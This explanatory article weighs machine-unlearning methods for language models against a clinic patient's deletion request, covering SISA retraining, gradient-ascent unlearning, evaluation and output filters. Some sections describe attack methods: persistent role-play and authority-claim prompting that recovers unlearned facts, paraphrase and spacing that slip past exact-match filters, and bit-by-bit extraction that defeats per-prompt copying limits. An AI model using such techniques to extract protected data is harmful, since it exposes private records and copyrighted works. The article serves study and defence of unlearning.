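The clinic could try to give the model the weights it would have had if it had not been trained on her notes. It could try to remove the model's knowledge of a fact, such as her dialysis, regardless of where the model learned it. Or it could stop the model from writing certain text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* against treating removal of data and suppression of outputs as interchangeable.

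Even if her notes no longer influence the model, it may still have information about the dialysis, because a doctor mentioned it in her daughter's file. The model may also infer it from what it learned about similar people, which Bogen and colleagues warn can happen even after retraining. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a 2025 paper on correlated knowledge, likewise found that related facts can help a model infer one that seems to have been removed.

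The same problem affects copyright. The image generator CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed studio pictures of him, only personal photographs in which he happened to appear. A model may also contain a text that it never outputs, like the assistants that refused to recite books they had memorised.

### Retraining one shard

The surest way to remove the influence of some data is to train a new model without it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use this as their standard. Because training is random, they compare the distributions of possible models. If A is the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, D the data and $d_u$ the part to remove, then for every set S of models

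$$\Pr[U(A(D),d_u)\in S]=\Pr[A(D\setminus d_u)\in S]$$

Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because any ε above zero allows some influence to remain.

Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the amount of retraining. The clinic could use it like this:

1. It divides its 5,000 patients into 20 shards of 250, with all of a patient's notes in the same shard.
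2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training.
3. It adds each shard's data in 50 slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. It combines the 20 models' predictions, for example by a majority vote.
5. When Mrs Lindqvist asks for deletion, it goes back to the last copy saved before her slice and retrains that one model from there.

With S shards and R slices, the best possible speed-up for one request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 times in this example, which happens only if her notes are in the last slice. The average speed-up over all slices is about 30 times. If eight patients ask at once, their notes will be in about seven shards, so the clinic has to retrain a third of its models.

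In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

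With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, points out that the operator has more models to train and store. A system that writes text would also have to run all 20 models for every token. Separate adapters would need less storage, though the tests of permissioned models showed that combining several adapters can reduce performance.

Some simpler systems can delete a record by subtracting its contribution to the model. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this by keeping part of the model as running totals. In tests, one deletion in 200 triggered a full rebuild, and the method came within two percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets. However, it predicts categories, so it couldn't write the clinic's letters.

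The clinic may not need SISA. If it kept the original model, it can repeat the fine-tuning without the notes of patients who asked for deletion that month. That is far cheaper than repeating the pretraining, which Bogen and colleagues describe as often prohibitively expensive. The clinic would still have to test the new model, because removing one patient's notes can expose another's.

### Adjusting the existing weights

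Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and changes its weights with some further training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, give a general formula for these methods. For gradient ascent, one of the earliest, the software minimises

$$J(\theta)=-\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}[\ell(x;\theta)]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}[\ell(x;\theta)]$$

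Here ℓ is the loss, $D_f$ is the data to forget, $D_r$ is the data to keep, and the two λs are weights that the developer chooses. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting Mrs Lindqvist's notes, while the second term keeps it good at predicting everyone else's. Some versions also penalise moving far from the model's original weights.

Gradient ascent can go too far because the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "dialysis" a probability of 0.9 after her name, which is a loss of 0.11. A model that had never seen her notes might give it 0.2, a loss of 1.6. Gradient ascent doesn't stop there and can push the probability down to one in a million, a loss of 13.8. A model that avoids the word this strongly also reveals information, much like one that never picks a secret digit.

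Unlearning too aggressively can ruin a model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B with a general accuracy of 26%. Some further training raised this to 55% and also restored 17 percentage points of accuracy on the material the model was supposed to have forgotten, which it had seemed to forget partly because it could hardly answer anything.

Later methods are gentler. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes unwanted answers less likely relative to the original model, and SimNPO is a simplified version. AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. RMU is designed to change the model's internal representations of the unwanted text while leaving those of other text unchanged.

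### Comparison with a retrained model

To test whether such a method worked, researchers retrain a model without the data and compare the two models. This is practical only on a small scale, so many use TOFU, a collection of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They fine-tune a model on all the authors, have it unlearn a few, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

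Approximate unlearning can fall far short of retraining. *Cascade* (2026) reports how much probability models gave to text they should have forgotten. The score was 0.98 before unlearning, between 0.58 and 0.89 after eight approximate methods, and 0.10 for a model retrained without that text. The retrained model's answers still overlapped somewhat with the forgotten ones, scoring 0.37, so zero overlap would be the wrong target.

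TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained model. A score of 0.99 means that the test found almost no sign of a difference, not that the model forgot 99% of the facts. With few questions, the test can miss a real difference.

Xu, Du and colleagues propose setting three thresholds before the test: how much of the target information may remain, how useful the model must still be, and how much unrelated behaviour may change. The model has to meet them under every attack tested, and again at later dates, because an update can bring the information back.

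### Forgotten facts that come back

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether persistent questioning could recover forgotten facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and had it unlearn two of the 200 authors (40 questions). A second model then generated prompts to elicit the facts, using eight general approaches such as role play, claims of authority and rephrasing, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

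| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The highest figure, 84.3%, is the average over eight kinds of attack on one method, which had the lowest forget quality of the four. It depends on the low threshold of 0.2, and it doesn't mean the attackers recovered 84.3% of the facts in full.

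Some answers counted as recovered were wrong. One of the researchers judged ten answers without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic judgement on seven. In one mismatch, the model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, yet the answer scored 0.739. In another, a correct answer scored 0.190 and wasn't counted as recovered.

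The comparison also lacks a model that never trained on the two authors. One recovered fact was that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. A model without the data would have got some answers right, or close enough to pass the threshold, and it isn't clear how many. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how much knowledge remained, but it's still good evidence that a high forget quality doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, since the recovery rates were so close to the rate without unlearning.

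Plain questions in seven other languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers. That test used a different measure, based on overlapping words, and had no persistent attacker, so the two figures aren't comparable.

An earlier experiment took more care to rule out guessing. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its original level, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), so those facts must have remained in the weights.

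In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to pick A, B, C or D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers instead, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right one first for most of the questions they had originally answered correctly.

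Some methods trained the model to disrupt its own calculations whenever it read text about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, seemed to let the answer form and then suppress it just before the output. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some suppressed answers rank first again. Knowledge of a whole field comes from many documents, so one patient's notes might be easier to remove, but that possibility is a poor basis for telling a patient that her data is gone.

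### A bottleneck before the output

Another option is to leave the weights alone and make memorised text harder to extract. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, November 2026) describes a method that inserts an extra layer between the main part of the model and the last step, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. During training, the layer adds noise to these numbers and is penalised for the information it lets through. The idea is that reciting a passage requires finer detail than writing ordinary sentences, so the layer should disrupt recitation before ordinary writing.

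They trained only the new layer. As a control, they trained an ordinary extra layer in the same place. The table shows how many passages from each book they could extract from Llama-3.1-8B with a probability of at least 0.1% per attempt. The passages overlap, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison.

| Book | Original model | Ordinary extra layer | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
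| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

For *Animal Farm*, adding any extra layer removed two-thirds of the extractable passages, so the comparison with the control matters. The bottleneck removed most of the rest, but it was much less effective for *Crime and Punishment*, where it reduced the number of extractable passages on Qwen3-8B from 600 to 122.

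Qwen did about as well as before on six benchmarks. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 59.8, while its score for following instructions rose from 15.5 to 25.2. The ordinary layer produced the same rise, so the gain can't be attributed to the bottleneck. Each token took 9% to 10% longer to generate.

El Zein and colleagues state that their results show memorised content is harder to extract, not that it has been removed from the weights. Anyone who has the model's files can remove the layer. This may be acceptable for a clinic that runs the model on its own servers, though the tests covered famous books, not private facts.

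### Blocking exact copies

An operator can also compare the output with the training text. MemFree, which Daphne Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this while the model is writing. The software first stores every run of n tokens from the training data in a compact index called a Bloom filter, which never misses a stored run but occasionally reports a match for one that was not stored. Before adding a token, it checks whether that token would complete a stored run and, if so, picks another. The output therefore never contains n consecutive tokens from the training data.

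Ippolito and colleagues proposed the method partly to show its limits. Suppose the index holds runs of six words, and one note reads "The nurse moved Mrs Lindqvist's dialysis to Tuesday at noon". The software blocks "dialysis" because it would complete a run of six words from the note. The model may write "weekly" instead and continue, producing "The nurse moved Mrs Lindqvist's weekly dialysis to Tuesday at noon". This passes because it shares no run of six words with the note. A paraphrase would share even less. Ippolito and colleagues found that models' output often gets past the filter in this way without any prompting, and that changes of style or formatting also get text through.

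Shorter runs would catch more copies but would also block common phrases. As with filters for secrets in the context, visible blocking can leak information, since a user could try sentences to learn which ones are in the notes. To block text about Mrs Lindqvist, the clinic also has to keep some form of that text in its index after she has asked for its deletion.

### Near access-freeness

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a mathematical limit on copying in 2023. Their definition, near access-freeness, compares the model p with a "safe" model that never had access to a protected work C. In its strictest form, it requires that for every prompt x and output y,

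$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

If the safe model has a $10^{-30}$ chance of writing a given page and k is 10, the real model's chance is at most about $10^{-27}$. The limit is much weaker for short texts. A safe model has a 0.01% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, so with k = 10 the real model's chance can be as high as about 10%.

One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and train models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on them. The combined model is

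$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\big(q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\big)}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At least one of the two models never saw the work, and p can't exceed that model's probability divided by Z, so $k=\log_2(1/Z)$. If the two models largely agree, Z is close to 1 and k is close to zero. If a work is in both halves, perhaps because a review quotes it at length, neither model is safe and the guarantee fails.

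Aloni Cohen showed in 2025 that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable word-for-word copying. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a user can still extract a book by asking for it one bit at a time, a method that also gets forbidden text past a filter. A safe model, which never saw the book, guesses each bit correctly half the time, while the real model is always right. The real model is therefore only twice as likely as the safe model to give each correct answer, which satisfies the limit with k = 1.

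Cohen's alternative is named after the clean room, a software industry practice in which engineers who have never seen a program's code write a compatible version, to avoid copying the original. Cohen's definition compares a person's real use of a model with the same use in an imagined clean room, where the training data contained neither the work nor anything derived from it. If the person would be unlikely to produce a copy in the clean room, they must also be unlikely to produce one in reality. The definition doesn't protect someone who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it, because they would copy it in either setting.

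Differential privacy provides this protection if each work, along with everything derived from it, affects only one entry in the training data. If the chance of copying a particular work is β in the clean room, the chance outside it is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta+\delta$. With ε = 2 and negligible δ, a chance of one in a million becomes at most about seven in a million. Unlike the limit from near access-freeness, this one covers any number of prompts. But the developer has to find all the quotations and copies of each work before training, and accept the drawbacks of private training.

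### Matching the method to the request

If a password or access key has leaked into the training data, its owner should cancel it, which makes any copy in the weights useless. The developer can then delete it from the data before the next training run. Until then, a filter that blocks exact matches works better for keys than for prose, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work. The filter would still miss a key written with spaces between the characters.

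Copyright complaints are often about what the model writes. A filter that catches close copies, perhaps combined with a bottleneck, can reduce this problem. Bogen and colleagues argue that no program can reliably apply the legal test of substantial similarity, so a filter will miss some infringing outputs and block some lawful ones. If the complaint is that the weights themselves contain a copy, as the Munich court held about song lyrics, blocking outputs isn't enough, and the developer would have to retrain without the work. In practice, a developer who publishes the weights would also have to retrain, because people who download them can leave out the filter.

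The best answer to Mrs Lindqvist's request is to fine-tune the original model again without her notes. Approximate unlearning could reduce the risk until the next scheduled retraining, but the clinic shouldn't describe it to her as deletion. The clinic also has to look beyond the model, because search indexes, caches and an agent's memories can bring deleted information back, as Xu, Du and colleagues note. It has to decide separately what to do with the sentence about her in her daughter's file.

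According to Bogen and colleagues, there is still debate over how far the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation extends to trained models. The right also has exceptions. For example, a clinic may be legally required to keep medical records for some years. It would then keep the patient's notes in its archive but could still remove them from the training data.
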